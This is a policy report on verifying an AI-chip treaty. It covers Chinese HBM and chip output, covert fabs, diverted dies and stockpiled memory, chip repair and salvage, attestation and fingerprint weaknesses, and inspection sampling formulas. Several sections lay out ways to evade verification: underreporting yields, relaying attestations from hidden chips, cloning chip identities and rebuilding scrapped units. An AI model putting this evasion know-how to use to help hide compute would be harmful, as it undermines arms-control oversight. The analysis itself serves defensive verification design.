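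Memory is the tightest limit. In April 2026, Telepolis.pl's *Chiny bawią się w obiecanki cacanki. Realnego postępu brak* reported that CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, was still only doing trial runs of HBM3, which its foreign rivals had long been selling. TecnoAndroid says that by September CXMT had reportedly begun making small quantities of the newer HBM3E, which Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon were testing. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) still found no Chinese company making HBM in volume.

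Downing also reports that Huawei is shipping its own HBM without naming the source. A treaty inspector could not complete a material balance for those chips, because the inspector would have no supplier's record to compare with Huawei's. The memory might come from a small domestic line, an old stockpile or a foreign seller, and each source would imply a different limit on how many chips Huawei could make.

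Low yields also make chips easier to hide. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei had reached a yield of close to 40% on its latest AI chips. Reporting a 40% yield as 35% would hide an eighth of the output. If output were 750,000 chips a year, that would be about 94,000 chips, or 47,000 H100e. Underreporting a 75% yield by the same five points would hide only a fifteenth. An outsider would also find a month of poor yields more believable at SMIC than at TSMC.

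Foreign suppliers still provide some independent evidence. Chinese factories use machines, spare parts and chemicals from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and a factory that bought enough light-sensitive coating for 12,000 wafers but declared 10,000 would have to explain the difference. But Scher and Thiergart are unsure whether raw materials are specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking, and a factory could claim it used the extra coating to make phone processors.

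This evidence will also shrink as China replaces foreign suppliers. Export controls on equipment slow Chinese production now, but they encourage that replacement and so may leave future inspectors with fewer outside records. Still, Tang and Tran see no sign that allowing H200 sales has changed China's push for self-sufficiency. Inspectors could eventually face the same problem in the United States, since Micron is American, TSMC makes advanced wafers in Arizona, and Amkor is building a packaging plant there.

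With so few outside records, the treaty would have to rely on inspectors inside Chinese factories. Scher and colleagues would have them monitor every stage from HBM and logic dies to testing, packaging and assembly. Their draft would halt production at any factory where tracking was not feasible, and the council could cap yearly output. Unclear ownership could complicate this. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is adding two dedicated factories that could outproduce comparable lines at SMIC, and that it is unclear who owns them. A treaty would need to make the host government responsible for every factory on its territory, whoever owned it.

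### Could a government build a secret factory?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody can build a covert factory for frontier AI chips today because it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for the next few years. Scher and colleagues call the supply chain "hard to clandestinely replicate", while acknowledging China's progress. Scher and Thiergart add that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip production, so their movements could reveal a covert project.

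The argument is strong for a factory like TSMC's. A leading-edge plant costs around $20 billion, takes years to build and needs constant deliveries of parts and chemicals. An EUV machine weighs more than 150 tonnes, and ASML's engineers install and service it. A government could disguise the building as an ordinary chip factory, but it would still have to obtain the machines.

China is trying to make its own EUV machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype in a secret government project. It had not yet produced working chips, and the government's target for doing so was 2028. The prototype was reportedly finished in early 2025, so it stayed secret for months. A country that could build these machines itself would escape the most useful check on secret factories, the sales records of a single foreign supplier.

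Undeclared chip production might not need EUV machines. SMIC makes the Ascend 950PR without them, using older lithography machines and more steps. Chinese companies bought many of these older machines before controls tightened, and China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. Any machines left undeclared when a treaty began could keep working for decades if their owners could find spare parts.

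Less efficient chips would lower the barrier further. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, was made with a 12-nanometre process that did not need EUV, and it used HBM2 memory, which Chinese companies already make. It has about an eighth of an H100's computing power on a die of almost the same size. Matching 10,000 H100s would take about 79,000 V100s, or 1,700 wafers at a 75% yield. A small line processing 1,000 wafers a month could make them in under two months. At a 25% yield, which is more plausible for an inexperienced team, it would need about five months.

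The buyer's data centre would then be harder to hide. Excluding cooling and other equipment, the 79,000 V100s would draw about 24 megawatts, compared with 7 for the H100s, so satellites would be more likely to spot the site. The buyer could split the chips among several buildings, but would need more buildings than for H100s.

Koopmanschap and Barten accept that secret factories become feasible as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. They argue that hidden data centres will still be the bigger problem, because a factory is larger and easier to find than the sites it supplies. That is probably right for a single search, but over several years a missed factory does more damage than a missed data centre because it keeps supplying new sites. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chip-making equipment as well as chips, which would help most if it started before anyone had reason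 to hide old machines.

A cheating government would probably find it easier to use an existing factory than to build one. Many plants can make 12- or 14-nanometre chips for ordinary customers, and a treaty that monitored only the most advanced factories would miss them. The draft treaty covers any factory "potentially producing" AI chips, which could include these plants, but it leaves the definition to an annex that nobody has written. Inspecting every such plant as closely as TSMC's would be expensive. It would be cheaper to monitor the lines that package dies with high-bandwidth memory, since even accelerators made with these older processes have to pass through one.

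## Component trade: dies, memory and boards that no unit registry counts

A registry of finished units would not count loose components, and Huawei has already used them to build accelerators on a large scale. The dies came from Taiwan and the memory from South Korea.

### The Sophgo order

Sophgo is a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes Bitcoin-mining machines. In 2023 and 2024 it ordered about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC as if for its own products, then diverted the dies to Huawei, according to an August letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026). US rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. But Clarke points out in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that Sophgo was not on a restricted list, and that it was not unusual for a chip designer to send designs to TSMC. The committee says front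 companies could lie to foundries about a chip's specifications and final user.

In October 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a die made by TSMC. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reports that TSMC told the American and Taiwanese governments and suspended shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department blacklisted Sophgo and issued the rule that makes foundries presume an advanced die is a controlled AI chip. It is less clear whether TSMC was penalized. The House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the department for holding TSMC accountable, but the committee's August 2026 letter still describes a $1 billion penalty as potential.

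In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the consultancy SemiAnalysis put the number of dies at more than 2.9 million. Government officials told Allen (2025) that the number was more than 2 million, according to *DeepSeek*, testimony to Congress with an attached report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Neither source published shipping records.

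Huawei's newer Ascend 910C needs two of these dies. Allen's industry sources said that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, and he cites a DeepSeek test in which a 910C ran models at about 60% of an H100's speed. If all the dies went into 910Cs, 2 million would produce chips equivalent to about 450,000 H100s, and 2.9 million would produce the equivalent of about 650,000. The second figure is close to Epoch AI's central estimate for all finished chips smuggled into China through 2025. The comparison is rough because the two estimates use different measures of performance, but one front customer at a foundry may have supplied about as much computing power as dozens of server smugglers.

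The discovery also depended on Huawei selling the chips openly enough for TechInsights to get one and take it apart. TechInsights could not have done this if the dies had gone to a secret military data centre.

Senator Warren explained in a July letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the foundry rule was weak because it relied on the licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which Washington was not enforcing. The Miami Herald reports that two other senators had warned in June that subsidiaries of Chinese companies could order custom chips from foundries. The November 2026 rule seems to have settled the matter by keeping the presumption about advanced dies.

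### Memory bought before the deadline

Huawei got most of its HBM by buying it before American export controls took effect, rather than through a front company at a foundry. Bloomberg reported on the planned controls in the summer of 2024, about four months before they took effect. Allen's sources said that Huawei used those months to stockpile enough for at least a year of planned production, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell companies. Purchases before the deadline were largely legal.

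Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million memory stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of export controls on 2 December 2024 and their full enforcement. A treaty would probably take years to negotiate, so buyers would have far longer to stock up.

Huawei's output provides a rough check on the estimate of 13 million stacks. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascend units in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. At four stacks per 910B and eight per 910C, those units contain about 7.9 million stacks. If a quarter of all packages failed and their memory was lost, Huawei used about 10.5 million. The remaining 2.5 million would be enough for roughly 300,000 more 910Cs. They may have gone to other Chinese designers or still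 be in storage, or the estimate may be too high. An inspector with the memory makers' delivery records could at least rule out the last explanation.

Some memory also reached China inside other products after the controls began. Patel and colleagues say that CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied non-functional chips with HBM mounted in them. They believe this trade has stopped because the revenue figures returned to normal, but they don't rule out other routes. An accelerator registry would not include these packages, since a chip that computes nothing falls below any performance limit.

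TechInsights later found parts from Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C, according to the committee's 2025 letter. South Korean suppliers said they no longer sold restricted components to Huawei, according to a forum post on SemiWiki. Both statements could be true if Huawei was using stockpiled parts.

### Why a loose die is worth little

TSMC's dies cost Sophgo about $170 each, judging by the $500 million order. An H100 costs around $31,000. Most of the difference is Nvidia's profit, but some of it reflects the other components a die needs before it can do useful work. Tom's Hardware describes the original Ascend 910 as a compute die, a second die for input and output, four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and two dummy dies. Without the HBM, the compute die has almost nowhere to store its data.

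| Component | What it still needs | Scarcest step |
|---|---|---|
| Loose die | HBM, packaging, a board, software | HBM in China; HBM or packaging elsewhere |
| HBM stack | A die designed to use it, packaging, a board | Packaging, if dies are in stock |
| Packaged die and memory | A matching board, power, cooling, software | The board |
| Empty board | A packaged die and memory | The packaged chip |
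| Failed unit | A diagnosis and a replacement part | Depends on the fault; hardest if it is inside the package |

Patel and colleagues thought China had enough TSMC and SMIC dies to easily make more than 805,000 Ascends in 2025, but not enough memory. For 2026 they forecast about 300,000 910Cs using only domestic memory, about 6% of the over 5 million possible if every die had high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They consider slower types of memory unsuitable for leading language models, and a die designed for HBM could not simply switch to them.

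Patel and colleagues' forecast may have been too pessimistic. Huawei's target of about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips for 2026 suggests it found more memory than they expected, though the newer chip may need a different amount and Huawei may miss the target.

HBM is scarce outside China too. The House Select Committee on China's *Letter to the Department of Commerce on DRAM Shortages* (January 2026) warned of a global shortage of HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell chips. Legitimate buyers would notice if a large part of an order went missing.

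But dies do not spoil, so a government could store a few hundred thousand before a treaty and wait for its own memory industry to catch up. The dies would be several years old by then, but they could still run models.

### Boards, repairs and salvage

Boards are the easiest component to replace. They supply power and connections, and many electronics factories can make them. The large boards that link eight Nvidia chips are harder to copy because they also carry Nvidia's own switch chips. Counting boards would therefore be a poor measure of computing capacity. Boards matter mainly for repairs, because a working board can bring a packaged chip back into use.

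AI chips fail often enough for this to matter. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta reported that faults in processors or their memory interrupted a training run on 16,384 H100s 220 times in 54 days. That works out at about 9% of the chips a year. A restart clears some of these faults, so the share that needs repair is lower.

Other companies repair the smuggled chips that Nvidia doesn't service. In July 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen small firms in China were repairing restricted Nvidia processors, mainly H100s and A100s. One repaired up to 500 a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. Another repaired about 200 a month. If the other ten also repaired 200 a month each, the firms would together repair about 32,000 chips a year, equal to roughly 5% of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled capacity. Repairs cost 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800), a small fraction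 of the price of a new chip.

Most repairs return a chip to its owner, so they don't add to the black market directly, but they do make undeclared chips last longer. If 9% of an undeclared stock of 100,000 chips failed each year and none were repaired, about 69,000 would still work after four years. If workshops could repair two thirds of the failures, about 89,000 would. Repair therefore undercuts both Nvidia's claim that smuggled systems are a technical dead end and the hope that an undeclared stock will soon wear out.

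Salvage can produce working chips that have no active registry entry. Suppose a data centre scraps two H100 units, one with a dead board and one with a dead processor. The registry closes both entries, but a workshop can combine the good processor and the good board into one working accelerator. Chinese workshops already do something similar with Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that US rules also keep out of China, by moving its processor and memory onto boards that fit in servers. An H100's die and memory are bonded together inside one package, so a workshop would normally move the whole package.

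Salvage could supply a large number of chips. If operators retired 3% of a world stock of 20 million chips each year, and one in ten of those 600,000 units still contained a working package, salvage could return 60,000 chips a year to use. Both rates are guesses, but newer and larger data centres will produce more scrap every year.

Warranty replacements create a similar problem on a smaller scale. An operator can report a working unit as failed, receive a new one and keep both, unless the maker requires the old one back. The register should therefore link each replacement to the return or destruction of the unit it replaces. A workshop could also give a rebuilt unit a false identity copied from a scrapped board.

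### Where registration should begin

Starting the register at the foundry would cover the Sophgo route. TSMC would record each large die after testing it, and Sophgo would then have to name the plant that packaged the dies or show them in storage. Sophgo received 2.9 million dies over about seven quarters, or roughly 400,000 a quarter. A quarterly check could have exposed the scheme after the first few deliveries, long before a laboratory bought the finished product.

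Deciding which dies to record is difficult, because recording every advanced die, including those for phones, would take well over a billion entries a year. A minimum size limit would be a useful filter, since the foundry can measure die size without trusting the customer. The Ascend 910B die covers about 666 square millimetres, several times the area of a typical phone processor. Some server processors and network chips would also exceed the limit, but their designers could explain them. A designer could avoid the limit by splitting an accelerator into several small dies, so the rule would also need to cover any die with connections for HBM.

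The table illustrates the workload, assuming annual output of 20 million H100s, a 75% yield and five HBM stacks per chip. It ignores packaging losses.

| Remedy | New records a year | Intrusion | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register finished accelerators only | 20 million | Low: the packaging plant reports its output | Everything that leaves before packaging |
| Register wafers, with a count of dies | About 420,000 | Moderate: foundries reveal customers' orders | Individual dies lost after cutting |
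| Register each working die | 20 million, each carried over to the finished chip | High: inspectors also need access to testing | Small dies that designers combine |
| Count HBM stacks | 100 million singly, or 100,000 in lots of 1,000 | Low to moderate: memory makers reveal sales | Makers that report falsely |
| Supervise scrap | About 600,000 retired units, plus 6.7 million failed dies | High: witnesses at data centres, factories and recyclers | Parts removed before the witness arrives |
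| Ban unauthorised salvage | One per permission | Low on paper, high if inspectors search workshops | Chips that were never registered |

Registering each die adds few records because the die's entry can become the accelerator's entry once a plant packages the die. The greater drawback is the loss of secrecy. The register would show Nvidia's orders months before the chips went on sale, and rivals would pay well for that information. Foundries already have to file quarterly reports and customer vetting forms under the American rule, as Warren's letter mentions, but they file them with one government. TSMC's customers would probably object much more if the information went to an international body that included China.

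Counting HBM in lots is the cheapest remedy in the table, and a jump of 7 million stacks in a month would be obvious in the memory makers' sales records. The count should include HBM inside any package, even a non-functional one, so that nobody can ship it uncounted inside another product. Counting would become less useful as Chinese memory makers expand, unless inspectors could also check their output.

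The salvage ban in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers only registered chips. Requiring permission for every swapped part would waste chips that need a minor repair. The technical body could instead license repair firms and require them to record each unit's identity when it arrives and leaves. An unlicensed workshop in Shenzhen would not comply, so the police would still have to find it.

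The most practical arrangement would start each registry entry with a large tested die, count HBM by the lot until the packaging plant uses it, and check a sample of the scrap. This would not reveal components that buyers had hoarded before the treaty, so the first declarations should list loose dies and memory as well as finished chips. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's TSMC dies to run out by mid-2026, so that stock may be gone, but a government that foresaw a treaty could build up another.

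## Hardware security tests: copied, swapped and counterfeit chip identities

Inspectors need to match each entry in a chip register to one physical chip. If they only counted chips, an operator could show them 100 accelerators at one site on Monday and the same 100 at another site on Tuesday. Inspectors could detect this from chip identities, provided that nobody can copy the identities or move them to other devices.

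### Four kinds of identity

A printed serial number is the cheapest kind of chip identity, but it identifies only the label or casing it is printed on. People in the Supermicro scheme allegedly moved serial numbers onto dummy servers using only a hair dryer. A repair shop that moves a processor to a new board also leaves the old board's number behind.

Counterfeiters of ordinary electronics have faked printed markings for years. For a 2012 report, the US Government Accountability Office bought 16 military-grade parts from online sellers, and none was genuine. The office had asked for rare, obsolete or non-existent parts, so the average counterfeit rate must be far lower. A Senate committee that year counted about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits in the American defence supply chain over two years, involving more than a million parts. Many were old chips that had been sanded down and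 re-marked. Neither figure predicts the counterfeit rate for AI accelerators, which come from a few makers and usually have a much shorter sales history.

Makers can also burn a number into microscopic fuses in the silicon. The number stays with the die through any repair, and software can read it. But it isn't secret, so a program between the chip and the inspector could record the number and replay it later.

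A secret key that never leaves the chip avoids this problem. The chip uses the key to sign a fresh random number, and the inspector checks the signature with the matching public key.

The fourth kind is a fingerprint called a physical unclonable function (PUF). It relies on tiny, unintended manufacturing differences, as *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026) explains. For example, when a common type of on-chip memory called SRAM powers up, each cell settles at 0 or 1, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. The maker records the pattern at the factory (enrolment), and an inspector later checks whether the chip still produces it.

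### One challenge and response

The H100 already has a secret key, which Nvidia added so that cloud customers could check that they were using a genuine chip with unaltered firmware. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how this check, called attestation, works. A treaty inspector could use it as follows:

1. The inspector's computer sends the chip a long random number, the challenge.
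2. The computer collects a chain of five certificates. Each one vouches for the next, from Nvidia's root certificate down to the chip's own. The computer uses its own copy of the root, in case somebody has tampered with the one supplied, and asks an Nvidia service whether any of the others has been revoked.
3. The chip signs a report containing the random number and 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. It derives the signing key from its fused secret and its firmware.
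4. The computer checks the signature and compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values.
5. The inspector looks for the chip's identity among the register's entries for that address.

Replaying a recorded answer would fail because the random number changes each time. But a correct answer proves only that the computer has reached the right chip, which may not be the one in front of the inspector. If the server has a hidden network connection, the answer could come from a chip in another building.

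### Cloning, swapping and counterfeiting

Suppose an owner wants to keep ten accelerators secret while the register shows 1,000. The table gives three ways to do it.

| Failure | On the register | In reality | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning: ten undeclared chips copy the identities of declared ones | 1,000 chips | 1,010 chips, with two answering to each of ten identities | Challenging both copies at the same time |
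| Swapping: ten lesser devices stand in for chips that have left | 1,000 chips | 990 chips at the site and ten elsewhere | A speed test |
| Counterfeiting: the owner declares 990 real chips and ten duds with invented identities | 1,000 chips | 990 declared chips and ten hidden ones | Comparing entries with the maker's production list |

Cloning alone is the least useful of the three. A cloned chip in another building would be at the wrong address, and one in the same building would make the physical count too high. Cloning is more dangerous when combined with swapping, because a cheap device with a copied key could pass an identity check in place of a missing accelerator. If inspectors accept that device as the real chip, they are less likely to notice the loss.

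Counterfeiting helps an owner whose purchases other governments already know about. If the seller reported 1,000 chips, declaring only 990 would raise questions, so the owner fills the gap with 10 counterfeits that carry invented identities. A corrupt registrar could add the same identities to the registry without any hardware attack.

A speed test should catch most swaps because the owner gains nothing by replacing a chip with an equally powerful one. But inspectors must test the speed and identity of the same device. Otherwise, a missing chip could answer the identity challenge over a network while another accelerator ran the speed test.

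### Published tests of attestation

Gu and colleagues tested an H100 as someone who controls the host server's software could. With the chip's protections switched on, they read more than four million locations in its control registers. All but about 0.2% returned zero, and 1,042 returned data whose purpose Nvidia had not documented. The chip encrypted the contents of commands but left much of the accompanying information readable. An attacker could change some of that information to repeat, reorder or skip commands.

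These flaws affect data moving between the processor and the accelerator, not the identity key. Gu and colleagues reported them to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the exposed information. Their threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package, which a state might well attempt.

An attack called TEE.fail, reported in October 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025), is more worrying for a registry. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area that even the computer's owner should not be able to read. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on recent Intel and AMD server processors, which also help to run Nvidia's attestation. The attackers needed physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment, whereas an earlier estimate for this kind of attack was about $170,000.

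Researchers extracted a secret attestation key from an Intel processor that Intel's checks still rated as fully trusted. They could then pass off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own and run work without the protections that the attestation was supposed to guarantee. They did not extract a key from an Nvidia accelerator, but an operator might use a similar trick to make a missing accelerator seem present by relaying an attestation from the real chip in another location.

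SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD published advisories, but according to SC Media, neither plans to issue mitigations. Both companies consider such physical attacks out of scope and expect the data-centre operator to keep intruders out. Intel indicated that a software update could not fix the memory encryption in current processors. Chuang and colleagues do not report a response from Nvidia.

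The companies' position makes sense for a bank renting computing from a large cloud company, but in a treaty inspection the operator may be the one attacking the server. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for proving facts about AI models with an H100, likewise excludes physically swapped accelerators, which an inspector would look for.

Inspectors could avoid relying on the operator's processor by moving accelerators into their own test server, which would have no outside network connection. This is possible because the H100s in eight-chip servers are removable modules, but technicians would have to shut the server down and handle expensive parts. The process would be too slow for every chip but reasonable for a random sample.

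Newer hardware makes routine checks easier but does not remove this problem. Gu and colleagues could test only one accelerator at a time because their system did not support attestation across several. By August 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) had described a multi-chip Blackwell system with attestation for the whole system and encrypted links between its chips. Verifying that system still involves attestation from an Intel processor and trust in the manufacturer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) says that location checks, which time a chip's replies to known servers, depend on the same chip-level attestation and reveal little during shipping and storage.

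### Published tests of fingerprints

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tried to identify accelerators without a secret key. Their program measures how long each of a chip's processing blocks takes to reach different parts of its memory. It needs neither special permissions nor the manufacturer's help. They tested it on five rented Nvidia chips.

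The pattern barely changed on an RTX 5090 gaming card running at full load for six hours, though this is a short test for a chip that may spend years in a hot data centre. A classifier also told that card from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy, but these are different products, with 170 and 188 processing blocks, which makes them easier to tell apart than two chips of the same model. An inspector would need to tell one H100 from another, and Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for that.

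The method looks more useful against swapping. An old V100 showed a single memory area, an H200 showed two halves with 66 blocks each, and a B200 showed two joined dies with 74 blocks each. The test would therefore expose a V100 passed off as an H200. An H20 might look more like an H200 because both use Nvidia's Hopper design, so inspectors should measure arithmetic speed too. The operator could refuse to run the program, but under a treaty the refusal would count against them.

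SRAM fingerprints change with voltage, temperature and age, according to *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026), so inspectors must tolerate some mismatched bits. Too strict a limit will reject genuine old chips, but too loose a limit will make forgery easier. Researchers have also used the effects of ageing to train classifiers that tell new chips from used ones, which could help expose scrap sold as new.

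Some "unclonable" chip fingerprints can also be cloned. *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory* (2025) explains that an SRAM fingerprint has so few possible responses that an attacker who obtains the raw ones can map them all. A device with that map could imitate the chip. *Quantum-Secure Physical Unclonable Function enabled by Silicon Photonics Integrated Circuits* (2026) describes both electronic and light-based fingerprints as vulnerable to cloning through side channels, such as leaked electrical signals. A registry would therefore have to guard its enrolment records as closely as secret keys.

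### Why a state is harder to stop than a smuggler

A smuggler usually has to resell chips quickly and has little reason to build a laboratory. A state can hold chips for years, buy extra ones to practise on and order domestic companies to help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review (Ansari, 2026), reports that commercial cheats mostly try to alter firmware or exploit software flaws, which signed firmware and a secure start-up process can largely prevent. Well-funded criminal groups could use commercial tools to read secrets from a chip's power use or disrupt its checks with sudden voltage changes. States could open the package, probe the circuits and edit them with an ion beam.

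Ansari argues that a treaty can rely on chips that aren't tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves signs that inspectors might find and attacks cost smugglers more than complying. Even a state would struggle to probe or edit thousands of chips one by one.

Gu and colleagues think that opening a chip to extract its key would probably damage it permanently, which strengthens this argument. A government that wants to use a diverted accelerator gains little by destroying it to copy its identity. Inspectors could x-ray a random sample of chips and cut open a few to look for alterations. Destroying 50 H100s this way would cost about $1.6 million at the draft treaty's 2025 price, which is affordable for a treaty body overseeing millions of them.

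But TEE.fail was cheap and left the accelerator untouched, so examining the accelerator would show no sign of the attack. One extracted Intel key also let the attackers sign false reports for any processor. A registry could limit that damage by requiring the specific key listed for each chip rather than any valid key. Inspectors would also need to use their own test server to rule out answers from elsewhere.

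Tamper evidence helps even less if somebody alters the chips before they leave the factory. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states, because one hidden flaw in a design could affect an entire production run. No chip would look tampered with, because all of them would have the same flaw. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for security features built into chips. Inspectors could scan a sample of chips and compare the circuits with an agreed design, but reliable ways to do this still need development.

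Tamper evidence and random inspection are probably enough against most smugglers and against a state that attacks finished chips one at a time, but they are not enough against a state that controls the chip's design or production, or that can fool the computer doing the test.

### Who controls the keys

Each H100's identity key is put into the chip during manufacture. Nvidia's certificate authority signs the certificate authenticating the key, and Nvidia also runs the service that reports revoked certificates, so it can both create valid identities and cancel them. Under a treaty, China would have to trust Nvidia, an American company, not to issue extra identities for secret American chips. The United States would have the same worry about Huawei.

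A thief who steals one chip's secret key can clone that chip's identity, but the registry can cancel that identity. If the factory kept copies of every secret key, someone who stole the copies could clone millions of identities. Something similar happened in 2011, when hackers stole information about the login tokens made by the security company RSA. RSA offered to replace its customers' tokens, which numbered about 40 million.

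If the chipmaker's certificate-signing key leaked, anyone who obtained it could create new identities that passed every signature check. Revoking the compromised certificate would stop that, but it would also invalidate the genuine chips that depended on it, and nobody can easily burn a new secret into a finished accelerator.

A good registry would prepare for a leak of the maker's signing key by recording each chip's public key when the chip leaves the packaging plant. It would then reject any identity missing from that list, even one with a valid signature. After a leak, the maker could issue new certificates for the listed public keys, and the chips would keep their original secret keys. Each chip should also generate its own secret key, so that no factory database holds a copy.

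The treaty body could countersign the list without access to anyone's secrets. It should also keep its own revocation list, because otherwise a government could pressure a maker to revoke a rival's genuine chips and make a compliant data centre appear to violate the treaty. Countersigning would not stop a maker from secretly keeping copies of keys or building in a flaw, so the treaty body would still have to check the hardware design.

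### Chips that already exist

Nvidia introduced accelerator attestation with the Hopper generation, starting with the H100. Older A100s and V100s lack it, and inspectors could not assume that other makers' chips have an equivalent. Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear how well even the H100 protects its key, and they think existing accelerators are probably insecure against the most capable states.

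Replacing existing chips with more secure ones would take years. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing more secure accelerators would take at least two years, and that these would need over a year more to make up most of the world's computing capacity. Ansari cites an estimate that is longer overall, with 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use. Fitting existing chips with a secure processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure might be faster, taking one to two years for development and about another year for production and installation. But technicians can fit enclosures only to chips they can find, so undeclared chips would not get them.

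In the meantime, inspectors could record each chip's serial number, any fused number and a timing fingerprint on their first visit, then put tamper-evident seals on the server. They should test the chips' speed before sealing the server, or they might register a chip that doesn't perform as it should. A timing fingerprint needs no cooperation from the maker, so it suits old stock, but somebody would first have to show that it can distinguish thousands of chips of the same model over several years. Until then, cameras and seals would protect against swaps better than the chip's own identity. Repairs would break the seals, so inspectors would have to attend them or test the chips again afterwards.

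## Sampling theory: how many missing chips inspectors can detect

Inspectors may have to shut down a server to check the identity and speed of a chip inside it. At ten minutes per chip, a team working 250 eight-hour days a year would need more than eight years to check a site with 100,000 chips. Inspectors would therefore pick chips at random from the register, ask to see them, and use the results to judge the rest. The number they need to check depends mainly on the smallest loss they want to detect.

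### The detection formula

Suppose the register lists ten chips at a site, two of them are missing, and inspectors ask to see three chosen at random. The first chip they pick has an 8/10 chance of being present. If it is, the second has a 7/9 chance, and if that one is also present, the third has a 6/8 chance. Multiplying these gives a 47% chance that all three are present, so the inspectors have a 53% chance of discovering the loss.

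For n checks among N registered chips, of which d are missing, the chance of overlooking the loss is

β = (N − d)/N × (N − d − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − d − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

and the chance of detecting it is 1 − β. This is awkward to solve for n, but there is a shortcut. Inspectors check a share n/N of the chips, so each missing chip has a 1 − n/N chance of escaping the sample. The chance that all d of them escape is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to the highest β that the treaty accepts gives

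n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Nuclear inspectors use the same formula. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*, explain that such approximations let inspectors work out sample sizes on hand-held calculators, though they then check slightly more items than necessary. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* finds that the exact calculation saves at most three checks in the cases that matter for nuclear inspections.

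The table applies the formula to 100,000 registered chips, with a 95% chance of detection (β = 0.05).

| Chips missing | Checks needed | Share of the site |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 299 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 2,950 | 3% |
| 16 | 17,100 | 17% |
| 1 | 95,000 | 95% |

When the sample is a small part of the total, the formula is close to n = 3N/d, so halving the loss that inspectors want to detect doubles the number of chips they must check. Sampling is therefore efficient for detecting large thefts but impractical for tiny ones. The 16-chip row is relevant because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its limit at 16 H100s. To be fairly sure that nobody had taken that many, inspectors would have to check a sixth of the site's chips.

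A clean sample cannot prove that no chips are missing. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO), which sets standards for inspecting plant shipments, warns that sampling can show only that a pest is rarer than a specified level, with a known level of confidence, and never that it is absent. Even if inspectors find all 299 chips they ask for, the operator could have removed 500, because a sample of that size would miss that many removals about 22% of the time.

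### From one site to 20 million chips

Detecting a loss of 1,000 chips out of 20 million worldwide takes about 60,000 checks. The loss is the same size as in the first row of the table, but only one chip in 20,000 is missing instead of one in 100.

That workload seems manageable. Baker roughly estimates that IAEA inspectors examine 140,000 items a year during inventories of nuclear plants, and also verify 25,000 seals. To estimate how much computing inspections would interrupt, he assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. At that rate, 60,000 checks would reduce the world's AI computing for the year by about 0.08%.

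Travel could be a bigger problem. Suppose the 20 million chips are at 200 sites of 100,000 each. Inspectors could make 299 checks at every site, or 59,800 in total. If they visited only a random half of the sites, and a cheat had taken all 1,000 chips from one site, they would have at most a 50% chance of catching the cheat, even if they checked every chip at the sites they visited. Baker cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide, compared with about 2,900 IAEA inspections a year, so visiting all of them annually is feasible. Visiting every cluster with just over 16 H100s would be much harder.

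Taking a few chips from each of many sites doesn't help a cheat avoid detection as long as inspectors check the same share of chips everywhere, because each missing chip then has the same chance of turning up in the sample. In its *Safeguards Technical Manual*, the IAEA (1982) gives an example with three ways of spreading a theft among seven groups of nuclear material. In each case, the chance of overlooking the theft is between 4.3% and 4.9%, just under the 5% that the plan allows.

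However, chips vary in power, and a cheat would take the most powerful ones. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines a similar weakness in nuclear sampling, where planners treat every item in a group as if it held the same amount of material. The usual remedy is to sort items into groups and calculate a sample size for each. Suppose a site has 50,000 H100s and 50,000 B200s, and inspectors want to detect a loss of 1,000 H100e. A cheat would need to take 1,000 H100s but only about 435 B200s, so inspectors would need to check 150 of the H100s and 344 of the B200s.

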